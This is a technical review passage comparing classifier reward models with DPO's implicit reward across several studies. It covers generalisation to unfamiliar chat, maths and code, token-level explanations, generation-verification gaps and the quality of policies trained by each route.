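Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, used the most data. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B separately on each of three datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena), with three random seeds, for a total of 27 runs per method. They tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets: the two it had not trained on, Nectar, OpenAI's summary comparisons and WebGPT, which contains answers to questions from a Reddit forum.

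Razin and colleagues used more models and far less data. They trained six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. One set of runs used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and the other used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. They tested all the models on the same seven sets of 200 pairs each.

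Zhang and colleagues replaced the human labels with artificial ones. They trained Mistral 7B as a "golden" reward model on the HH-RLHF dialogues and treated its scores as the true rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores give the exact probability that each response is preferred, so they could check predicted probabilities as well as rankings. The models they compared were Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B.

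The training settings differ widely. The learning rate in the table sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 22,000 to over 100,000 | 2,000 or 1,000 | about 4,700 |
| Passes, classifier | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Passes, DPO | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Learning rate, classifier | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
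| Learning rate, DPO | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Beta | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The studies also differ in how they tried to make the comparison fair. Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately. They tried several learning rates and numbers of passes, along with several values of beta for DPO, and kept the settings with the highest validation accuracy on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues used the same settings for both methods and confirmed that both fitted the training pairs equally well, with an accuracy above 99.3%.

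Zhang and colleagues say they used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, but their appendix lists a learning rate ten times as high for the classifier as for DPO, and batches of 128 pairs for the classifier and 64 for DPO. By those figures, the DPO model took only about 73 training steps. Razin and colleagues' models took about 310 steps at the same learning rate to fit their UltraFeedback pairs. The DPO models in the golden-reward experiment may therefore have stopped training well before they had learned all they could, which would exaggerate the classifier's lead.

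Such choices can matter as much as the method. In Lin and colleagues' search with Gemma 7B, validation accuracy ranged from 78.1 to 80.5% for DPO and from 80.0 to 81.4% for the classifier, depending on the settings. The best classifier beat the best DPO model by 0.9 points. That DPO model was trained for two passes. With one pass and the same learning rate and beta, DPO scored 78.1%, so limiting both methods to one pass would have widened the gap to 3.3 points. The researchers did not repeat the search for the other two datasets or for Mistral, where either method might have done better with different settings.

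### Held-out pairs from the training dataset

Lin and colleagues found that the two methods tied on "familiar" data, meaning held-out pairs from the training dataset. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over three seeds, and those for "unfamiliar" data are also averaged over the five other datasets.

| Model | Training data | Familiar, classifier | Familiar, DPO | Unfamiliar, classifier | Unfamiliar, DPO |
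|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Chatbot Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 7B | Chatbot Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
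| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

On familiar data, the classifiers average 76.6% and the DPO models 76.7%, and the classifier scored higher in 52% of runs. Individual gaps range from 3.6 points in DPO's favour to 2.7 points in the classifier's.

Razin and colleagues found a large gap instead. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, their classifiers averaged 75.2% accuracy and their DPO models 64.6%, and the classifier scored higher for every model and seed. With 200 test pairs, the standard error of the gap is roughly 4.5 points or less, so the 10.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

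After training on RewardMATH, the two methods scored 97.1% and 97.2% on held-out pairs. Both scores are so close to 100% that they are weak evidence about which method is better.

The choice of dataset accounts for a small part of the disagreement. On UltraFeedback alone, Lin and colleagues' classifiers also led DPO by an average of 1.7 points. The amount of training data may better explain the rest. Their Gemma 2B models, trained on the full dataset, reached 77.5% as a classifier and 74.8% with DPO. The classifier's accuracy was about 2 points higher than Razin and colleagues' average after 2,000 pairs, and DPO's was about 10 points higher. The comparison is rough because the models and test pairs differ, but it suggests that DPO needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Shi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 Large also suggested this.

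The five passes over the training data could also be the cause. A model that gets over 99% of its training pairs right but only 65 to 75% of new ones has memorised many labels, and this may harm DPO more than the classifier. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern with other learning rates and values of beta on Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not vary the number of passes or pairs in these checks. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier could not memorise random labels, but Razin and colleagues' results show that classifiers can evidently memorise individual labels if they train for long enough on a small dataset.

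### Chat data from other sources

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the two methods no longer tied on the unfamiliar datasets. The classifier had a higher average than DPO in all nine rows of the table, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, and it won more than 90% of the comparisons across runs. They report a mean gap of 3 points and a maximum of 7.

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset was a poor guide to which method would score higher on other datasets. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF scored 3.6 points higher with DPO than as a classifier, but on the other datasets it scored 2.0 points lower.

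With Gemma 2B, DPO beat the classifier in 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, but by no more than 1.3 points. These included UltraFeedback and Nectar after training on Chatbot Arena. The classifier's largest leads were close to 5 points, including on Nectar after training on HH-RLHF (68.9% against 64.0%) and on WebGPT after training on UltraFeedback (62.2% against 57.3%).

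Moving to another dataset changes the prompts, the models that wrote the responses and often the labelers. To separate these changes, Lin and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemma 2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same labelers had judged. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B trained with iterative DPO write new responses. GPT-4 then labeled the new pairs by the procedure used for the original dataset.

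The classifier was more accurate in both tests. The first test doesn't fully isolate the effect of changing the source text, because summaries of news articles also differ from summaries of Reddit posts. The second is especially relevant to iterative DPO, where the policy's responses change each round and the scorer must remain accurate on them.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports a related pattern in reasoning tasks. DPO's implicit reward was competitive at picking the best of several complete answers but worse than Q-RM, an explicit reward model, on ProcessBench. That benchmark tests whether a scorer can find the faulty step in a solution. The paper suggests that a model trained on whole responses can overfit to regularities in their structure that do not carry over to another format. ProcessBench changes the task as well as the format, so this is only indirect support for the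 results on chat data.

### Reworded and translated answers

A dataset from another source can differ in meaning as well as wording. Razin and colleagues tested for a token-level shift, in which test responses mean the same as familiar ones but use different words. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase both responses in each UltraFeedback test pair, keeping as little of the original wording as possible, and translate them into French and Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged 9 as possibly wrong.

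The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models and three seeds:

| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback, classifier | Trained on UltraFeedback, DPO | Trained on RewardMATH, classifier | Trained on RewardMATH, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
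| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the classifiers averaged 66.5% accuracy on the three reworded sets and the DPO models 60.2%. The researchers conclude that DPO is less robust to changes of wording. The classifiers were more accurate on every version, but they had started from a higher score, and the results don't show that rewording harms DPO more. Paraphrasing lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 6.5 points and DPO's by 6.7, while translation into French lowered the classifiers' by 10.7 points and DPO's by only 3.0.

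Razin and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this. Even the original test pairs use different words from the training pairs, so they attribute part of the gap there to token-level effects too. On that view, much of the loss in DPO's accuracy already appears on the original pairs, before any paraphrasing. The UltraFeedback results fit this account but cannot confirm it, since other weaknesses could also lower DPO's accuracy on new pairs.

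The RewardMATH results are much stronger evidence. Both methods scored 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on the maths pairs from RewardBench the classifiers scored 98.8% and the DPO models 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The classifier scored higher for every model and seed. Razin and colleagues treat the change of test set as a token-level shift because both sets contain maths. However, the sets come from different collections, so the style of the solutions may also differ. The result is therefore clearer evidence that the DPO models failed to transfer between maths datasets than that wording alone caused the failure.

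The study also tested a third kind of scorer, which prompts the language model to judge whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Its scores on these tests were much closer to the classifier's than to DPO's. It averaged 66.6% on the reworded UltraFeedback sets and, after training on RewardMATH, 91.8% on RewardBench maths. Like DPO, this scorer uses the language model's full output layer, so the size of that layer alone can't explain DPO's weaker results.

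### Maths and code after training on chat

DPO did better when the test pairs were about a different subject from the training data, which Razin and colleagues call a domain shift. After training on UltraFeedback, the DPO models averaged 72.0% on the two maths sets and one code set, against 62.1% for the classifiers.

DPO beat the classifiers by 22.4 points on RewardBench maths and 7.6 on RewardBench code, but the two methods tied on RewardMATH. On RewardBench maths, the classifiers scored close to chance, and their scores varied more between seeds than on any other test, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

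In the opposite direction, from RewardMATH to chat and code, the classifiers averaged 50.5% and DPO averaged 51.7%. Both methods scored below 50% on all four chat sets, so neither had learned anything useful there, but DPO led by 13.6 points on code.

The table also shows that DPO models trained on chat scored 73.7% on RewardBench maths, while those trained on maths scored 51.5%. If the test mainly measured the ability to recognise correct maths, training on maths should not have produced a score 22 points lower than training on chat. Success on these pairs probably depends partly on other features, such as the length or style of the solutions, which the two training sets may reward differently. DPO's lead here is therefore weak evidence that it judges unfamiliar subjects better.

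Lin and colleagues obtained the opposite result on the same benchmark. Their Gemma 2B models, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83.0% as classifiers and 71.7% with DPO on RewardBench's Reasoning section, which consists of maths and code. With maths and code weighted equally, Razin and colleagues' classifiers averaged 63.4% and their DPO models 78.4%. The classifiers' scores differ by about 20 points between the two studies and DPO's by only about 7, so most of the reversal comes from the classifiers' low scores in Razin and colleagues' smaller experiment.

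The amount of data is again one possible reason. A classifier's new output layer has to learn from the pairs what a high score should mean, and 2,000 chat comparisons may not be enough to learn a rule that also works for maths. The other Reasoning scores in Lin and colleagues' study are consistent with this. After training on Chatbot Arena, which has 22,000 pairs and is the smallest of their training sets, DPO led by 73.6% to 62.0%. After training on HH-RLHF, which has 115,000 pairs, the classifier led by 70.3% to 65.0%. But the three datasets also differ in content, and these results are for a single model, so size may not be the cause.

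The pattern was similar on average across the four RewardBench sections that Lin and colleagues tested. The classifier averaged 69.4% against DPO's 63.8% after training on UltraFeedback, and 68.5% against 61.6% after HH-RLHF, but DPO led by 60.1% to 56.3% after Chatbot Arena. They suggest that DPO may have gained there because Chatbot Arena and part of RewardBench both consist of chat. That cannot explain DPO's 11.6-point lead in Reasoning, an ability that they say needs further study.

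The evidence for classifiers is therefore much firmer on chat than on maths and code, although even on chat DPO led with the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2.5 models on RM-Bench. The models compared in these three studies have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Predicted probabilities and reward margins

With a golden reward model, Zhang and colleagues could test both whether a scorer ranked two responses correctly and how accurately it predicted the probability that one would beat the other. On validation data, the classifier's predictions were closer to the true probabilities than DPO's.

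This result needs caution because it depends on the scale of the implicit reward as well as its order. Zhang and colleagues' description of the comparison gives a formula for DPO's predicted probability that leaves out beta, although they include it later when they define their training method. With beta at 0.05, leaving it out would make every margin 20 times too large. A correct margin of 0.4, which means a probability of 0.60, would become 8, which means a probability of 0.9997. The calculation may still have included beta, in which case the short training could have caused the opposite error, making margins too small and predictions too close to 0.5.

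Their second test avoids the problem of scale. For each prompt, they generated between 2 and 16 responses and checked whether each scorer could identify the ones the golden model ranked best and worst. The classifier was more accurate at every number of responses. The value of beta in the formula does not affect which responses a scorer picks, but the short training might.

The golden model may also have given the classifier an advantage. Both are language models that output a reward, so the classifier had to learn a function similar to its own. Human preferences may be harder for it to represent. When Zhang and colleagues instead took labels from a language model prompted to act as a judge, their classifier still predicted 82.4% of the judge's choices correctly. But in that test they compared the classifier with other judges, not with DPO, so it is unclear whether it would still outperform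 DPO on those labels.

In another experiment, they trained a DPO policy on a mixture of the original labels and the classifier's predicted probabilities. Its implicit reward was more accurate than ordinary DPO's. The same kind of policy can therefore represent a better reward than it learns from binary labels alone, so at least part of DPO's disadvantage in this setting comes from how it learns.

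Razin and colleagues measured the size of the reward margins, regardless of which response was correct. They divided each margin by the standard deviation of the model's rewards on that test set to put both methods on a common scale. The classifiers had larger average margins in every category. After training on UltraFeedback, their averages were 1.01 against 0.81 for DPO on held-out pairs, 0.98 against 0.76 on reworded pairs, and 0.81 against 0.73 on maths and code.

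They count this as a further advantage of classifiers, because some of the same researchers had already shown that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives all responses similar scores. But larger margins help only if the ranking is right. On RewardBench maths, the classifiers trained on UltraFeedback had slightly larger margins than the DPO models (1.09 against 1.06) but ranked only 51.3% of the pairs correctly, so a policy trained on their scores would receive a strong signal that is wrong almost half the time.

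## Explanations for the difference in generalisation

On unfamiliar chat data, classifiers were usually more accurate than DPO models trained from the same language model on the same pairs. Apart from the training settings, the two methods differ only in how they compute the reward, so researchers have looked for the cause in that difference. One proposal is that DPO has to learn to write good answers, while a classifier only has to recognise them. Another is that DPO relies too much on particular words, and a third is that it takes part of its score from unfinished responses. Reliance on particular words has the best support, but it does not explain why DPO models sometimes do better on maths and code.

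### Writing good answers and recognising them

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, which computer scientists call a generation-verification gap. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check but may take an hour to solve. A classifier only checks responses, whereas a DPO model's reward depends on how likely it is to write the response, so the DPO model seems to face the harder task. Lin and colleagues attribute this idea to Dong and colleagues' *RLHF Workflow* (2024), and Razin and colleagues also trace it to Singhal and colleagues' *D2PO* (2024).

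*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument furthest. It proposes an explanation for why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO, even though a classifier cannot add information about human preferences to the pairs it learned from. The explanation relies on the observation that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even if the network is large enough for both. If people choose between summaries by a fairly simple rule, a classifier can learn the rule from a limited number of pairs. The policy that best follows the rule is more complicated, because the right choice of each token depends on what could come after it. RLHF learns the simple rule from human labels and then computes the policy without further labels, whereas DPO has to learn the complicated policy from the labels themselves.

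Swamy and colleagues argue that learning a policy can be harder than learning a reward function, even though every reward function corresponds to an optimal policy and every policy to an implicit reward. Adding up a DPO policy's log-probabilities gives its implicit reward, but finding the optimal policy for a reward takes reinforcement learning. A DPO model's token scores correspond to the quantity $q^*$ in the theory above, which averages over everything the model might write next. On this view, a DPO model that has learned the reward has also learned the policy, and it needs enough data for both.

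The argument predicts that DPO should be the weaker scorer even on familiar data. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how well three kinds of scorer predicted held-out human choices between Reddit summaries. The table gives the likelihood of the correct labels, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses:

| Scorer | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.593 | 0.610 |
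| DPO without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Likelihood depends on the scale of the rewards, and therefore on beta, so these figures alone could mislead. But the scorers ranked in the same order when each picked the best of up to 25 summaries, a test that scale doesn't affect. Training without a reference model closed more than half of the likelihood gap at both sizes. Razin and colleagues' classifiers also still outperformed DPO without a reference model, so in both studies the reference model was not the whole cause.

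### Can a scorer recognise answers it cannot write?

Razin and colleagues argue that a model trained with DPO can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. They consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect, and call a scorer a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it gives every correct response a reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. They construct a policy whose implicit reward meets this standard by multiplying the reference model's probability for each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The implicit rewards of correct and incorrect responses then differ by exactly $\delta$, but the probability of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

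Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts. With a beta of 0.1 and a reward margin of 0.5 between correct and incorrect answers, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5$, or about 148. The new policy would rank every answer correctly but still solve the problem only about once in seven million attempts.

A DPO model could do most of its checking at the last token. It could assign the same probabilities as the reference model, except that it would make the end-of-text marker less likely after a wrong answer. The implicit reward of a complete answer would then depend on that one probability, which the model computes after reading the whole answer, much as a classifier computes its score.

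The factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is not always small. With the beta of 0.01 that Razin and colleagues used in their experiments, a margin of 0.5 gives $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. By the same algebra, a model that scores correct responses above every incorrect one by that margin must have odds of generating a correct response at least $e^{50}$ times the reference model's. It would therefore answer correctly almost every time, unless the reference model's chance of success was astronomically small. The theorem still refutes the claim that recognising good answers requires generating them, since a correct ranking needs only a positive margin. But a DPO model that separated all good answers from all bad ones by a wide margin would usually generate good answers too.

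They tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt listed the points and connections of a random network with ten points. The chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected response listed the same points in an invalid order. The researchers started from Pythia 1B, a small open language model, trained classifiers and DPO models on 1,000 such pairs, and tested them on 200 more.

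Both methods ranked all the training pairs correctly. On the test pairs, the DPO models scored 99.3% and the classifiers 98.0%, a difference of less than three pairs. Yet when the DPO models wrote one route for each network in the training and test sets, none of the routes was valid. The results were similar with 8 or 12 points, with more or fewer connections, and with other learning rates and values of beta.

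The models' failure to write a valid route in 1,200 attempts is weak evidence that DPO did not make valid routes more likely. If a network has only one valid cycle, a random ordering of its ten points has about one chance in 180,000 of describing it. DPO could have made valid routes ten times as likely, and the models could still have written none. The important result is that the models had nearly perfect accuracy but still could not do the task.

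The task may also suit DPO unusually well. Each step of a route either follows a connection listed in the prompt or doesn't, so a scorer can judge a route token by token. The helpfulness of an answer is harder to judge this way. The experiment therefore shows that a generation-verification gap does not by itself make DPO a worse scorer. DPO may still need more labels than a classifier to learn some kinds of preference, which would be a weaker version of Swamy and colleagues' claim.

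### What the gap may explain about policies

A policy can be good at recognising correct answers but useless as an assistant because it almost never writes them. The generation-verification gap could therefore still explain why RLHF often produces better policies, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.

Swamy and colleagues tested this by looking for tasks without a gap, where a classifier should not help. They first trained a policy with DPO and had it write new summaries. They then ranked these with a classifier trained on the original pairs, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. For ordinary summaries, the extra round raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate against human-written summaries from 49.7% to 59.3%. A second pass of DPO over the original pairs raised it to only 52.2%.

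They then asked for two-word summaries. Writing a good one should be about as easy as recognising one, because there is so little to plan. As expected, the extra round raised the win rate only slightly, from 21.9% to 23.2%.

The other test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Neither the policy nor the classifier could see the human-written summary. Scoring by this measure requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out, so recognising a good summary is no easier than writing one. The extra round changed the average score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of DPO reached 0.358.

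The ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation. The classifier has no access to the hidden summary, so it may have ranked the new summaries badly, and no theory predicts that training on bad labels would help. The result for two-word summaries is better evidence, although a policy has little room to improve when it writes only two words.

Swamy and colleagues also argue that summaries are easier to judge than to write, based on a comparison of model sizes. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote the candidates, a classifier with 1.4 billion parameters picked summaries about as good as those picked by one with 6.9 billion, whereas larger policies wrote better summaries. This fits the hypothesis, but the larger classifier may have had too few labels to benefit from its size.

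Their hypothesis also predicts that the difference between policies will disappear with enough preference data, because the labels would eventually determine the whole policy. In their experiments, the difference stayed at 10 to 12 points of win rate however much of the dataset they used. They conclude that summarisation would need far more data than is available. This may be right, but it means the prediction remains untested.

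### Reliance on particular words

Razin and colleagues propose that DPO generalises worse because it learns too much about the particular tokens in its training pairs. They derived this from how one training step on a pair changes the reward of another response.

Training a classifier raises its reward for another response if that response's hidden representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. These representations come from a pretrained language model and partly encode meaning, so training on "Yes" can also raise the reward for "Sure", even though the words share no tokens.

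The formula for DPO, again with fixed hidden representations, is

$$\Delta\hat r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-\hat m)\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_c)\,\langle\mathbf h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\mathbf h_{x,y_{c,<l}}\rangle - \sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_r)\,\langle\mathbf h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\mathbf h_{x,y_{r,<l}}\rangle\Big]$$

Each term multiplies the similarity of two tokens' contexts, in angle brackets, by the coefficient $\rho$ mentioned earlier. For a token $a$ in context $A$ and a token $b$ in context $B$, it is

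$$\rho = \mathbb 1[a=b] - \pi(a\mid B) - \pi(b\mid A) + \sum_v \pi(v\mid A)\,\pi(v\mid B)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability of each token in the other's context. The last term is larger when the model predicts similar tokens in both contexts.

The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens. For different tokens, it is likely to be negative if each would fit well in the other's context. Synonyms often do, so raising the reward of a chosen response can lower the reward of another response that makes the same point in different words. If neither token would fit in the other's context, the subtracted terms are close to zero and the coefficient is slightly positive.

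For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the training pair has "Yes" as the chosen response and "No" as the rejected one. Each answer is one token, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4, "Sure" 0.3, "No" 0.2 and "Never" 0.1. The last term of the coefficient is then $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.30$. The coefficient is $-0.3-0.4+0.30=-0.40$ between "Sure" and "Yes", and $-0.3-0.2+0.30=-0.20$ between "Sure" and "No". DPO's change for "Sure" is the first coefficient minus the second, or −0.20.

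For the classifier, suppose each answer has a hidden representation of two numbers, the first of which reflects agreement: (1.0, 0.5) for "Yes", (0.9, 0.4) for "Sure", (−1.0, 0.5) for "No" and (−0.9, 0.4) for "Never". Subtracting the representation of the rejected answer, "No", from that of the chosen answer, "Yes", gives (2, 0). The dot product of this difference with each answer's representation gives the change in that answer's reward. The table omits the positive constants in both formulas, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

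| Response | Change in classifier's reward | Change in DPO's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Sure | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| No | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Never | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The classifier has learned that "Sure" is better than "Never". DPO has learned nothing about which of the two is better. It has lowered both by the same amount because "Yes" was more probable than "No" before the step, and it would have raised both if "No" had been more probable.

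Razin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, DPO does not generalise to tokens that never occurred as training responses. The hidden representations must stay fixed, all training responses must be one token long, DPO and the sequence classifier must both be able to fit the training pairs perfectly, and the training steps must be small enough. DPO then gives both tokens in any pair of these unseen responses the same reward, so its accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%, however long it trains and however good the representations are. This is because a training step on "Yes" and "No" changes only the final layer's weights for those two tokens, so it cannot change the odds between "Sure" and "Never".

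The theorem concerns the direction that separates the chosen representations from the rejected ones by the widest margin. After enough training, the classifier correctly ranks at least the test pairs that this direction ranks correctly. The classifier can fail too if the representations do not distinguish agreement from disagreement in the new words, so the theorem does not guarantee success.

Real training is more favourable to DPO than the theorem's setting because it also changes the hidden representations. A step that moves them toward "Yes" can also make similar words more likely, as happened with "yes" in the experiments on likelihood displacement. Real responses are also long enough to share many tokens with the training data. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case of the weakness, and experiments are needed to measure how much of it remains in practice.

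### The Persona experiment

Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They used 80 prompts to train classifiers and DPO models from four small language models, this time adjusting all the weights.

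With the original responses, both methods were 100% accurate on training prompts and new prompts. The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The classifiers remained 100% accurate, but the DPO models' accuracy fell to 2.2% on training prompts and 1.9% on new ones.

The representations behaved as the theory requires. Before any preference training, Razin and colleagues computed the widest-margin direction from the original responses and tested it on the paraphrases. It ranked all of the paraphrases correctly for the instruction-tuned language models, and about 97% for the others.

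An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the DPO models had learned something that reversed the ranking, rather than merely failing to recognise the new words. The cause may have been the word "My", which opened two of the four rejected responses in training and none of the chosen ones. Both paraphrases that express agreement also begin with "My", so a DPO model that had learned to make "My" less likely as an opening would rank these paraphrases lower. If so, the experiment does show that DPO relies on particular words, but the 2% figure partly reflects an unlucky choice of phrases, and other paraphrases might have given a much higher accuracy.

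On real chat data the effect was much weaker, and paraphrasing lowered both methods' accuracy by about the same amount. No experiment has measured how much of the gap on real data comes from reliance on particular words.

The scorer that uses a language model's probability of "Yes" as the reward always scores that one token, whatever the response contains. Razin and colleagues show that the change in its reward after one training step depends mainly on hidden representations, and that the coefficient for the chosen response is never negative. The scorer also ranked the Persona paraphrases perfectly. DPO's poorer generalisation therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens.

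### Scores from unfinished responses

A standard classifier scores a response only at its end, whereas DPO adds up a score for each token, computed from the representation of the text before it. Early representations can be misleading, because an answer may begin with a confident explanation and end by contradicting it, or start badly and then correct itself.

To test whether this causes DPO's lower accuracy, Razin and colleagues gave a classifier the same disadvantage by averaging the hidden representations at all positions in the response and applying the one-number output layer to the average. They trained this version from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with three random seeds, alongside the standard classifier and two DPO models, one with a reference model and one without.

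The averaging classifier performed much like the standard one. It was more robust to rewording than either DPO model and had no advantage over them on maths and code. Using unfinished responses is therefore not enough to produce DPO's pattern of results.

The test used only one language model and one training dataset. The averaging classifier also differs from DPO because it applies the same weights at every position, while DPO's weights depend on which token comes next. Razin and colleagues also acknowledge that unfinished responses may matter when the last token can change the meaning of the whole answer, which is probably rare in UltraFeedback.

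### DPO's unexplained lead on maths and code

None of these explanations predicts that DPO should ever do better than a classifier. DPO's reliance on particular words implies only that classifiers should lose their advantage when the subject changes, because their representations may not carry over either. Yet Razin and colleagues found that, after training on chat, DPO models were clearly ahead of classifiers on two of three maths and code tests. They leave the reason to future work.

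DPO's lead extended beyond a few language models. On RewardBench code, DPO was more accurate than the classifier in 72% of the comparisons between models with the same starting point and seed, and the rest were ties. On RewardBench maths, DPO was more accurate in 78% and less accurate in 22%. On RewardMATH, each method was more accurate in 39%. Among models trained on maths instead of chat, DPO was more accurate in 89% of the comparisons on code.

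The scorer that uses the probability of "Yes" did no better than the classifiers. After training on chat, it got 49.7% of the RewardBench maths pairs right and averaged 61.6% over the three maths and code sets, both well below DPO. The weakness therefore also occurs without the classifier's newly added output layer. The classifiers and the "Yes" scorer both judge a response from a representation of the whole text, and what they learn from chat may not apply to representations of maths solutions and programs.

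The same effect might explain why the Tülu 2.5 DPO models outscored classifiers trained on the same data on RM-Bench, but this is untested, and the published scores fit this explanation badly. RM-Bench's maths and code problems are very different from most of the conversations in the training data, although the StackExchange answers presumably include some programming. If unfamiliar subjects favoured DPO, its lead should have been larger in maths and code, but it came mostly from chat.

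Another conjecture, which fits the RM-Bench scores better, is that DPO may have an advantage when two responses differ by only a few tokens. Any words shared at the start of both responses contribute equally to the two implicit rewards and cancel in the margin, so only the tokens from the first difference onwards affect it. A classifier has to detect the same small change in a representation of the whole text. Many RewardBench code pairs differ this little, as do RM-Bench's chat pairs before the changes of style, and DPO did well on both. The two methods scored nearly the same on RM-Bench's maths and code pairs, for which GPT-4o wrote the two answers separately.

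This conjecture is also untested and has problems of its own. In six of the nine RM-Bench comparisons for each prompt, the two responses have different styles, so they often differ in far more than a few tokens. If small differences favoured DPO, its lead should be concentrated in the other three, where the styles match. Its lead in those three was only slightly larger than its lead overall, averaging 4.8 points compared with 3.8 across all domains and the four training datasets. The conjecture also does not explain why DPO did better on RewardBench maths after training on chat than after training on maths.

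## Language models trained by each route

Most developers use a reward only to get a better policy. Policies trained with a classifier have mostly outperformed those trained with DPO on the same preference pairs, although the lead ranges from barely measurable to large. The two routes differ in more than the reward, because a classifier also lets the policy learn from responses it has just generated and from unlabeled prompts.

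### DPO against a classifier with PPO

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two routes on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. For each dataset, they trained two policies, both starting from Tülu 2 13B. They trained one with DPO on the pairs. For the other, they trained a classifier of the same size on the same pairs, then ran PPO against it on the dataset's prompts. They tested the policies on 11 benchmarks in six categories, including factual knowledge, coding and safety. The starting model averaged 56.8.

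| Training data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outscores DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but it is small. Their appendix gives PPO's average on UltraFeedback as 61.7 instead of 62.2, apparently with the same settings. If that 0.5-point gap comes from repeating the run, chance alone can change a score by almost as much as the choice of method does. The dataset mattered far more, since the best DPO policy in the table scored 6.3 points higher than the worst.

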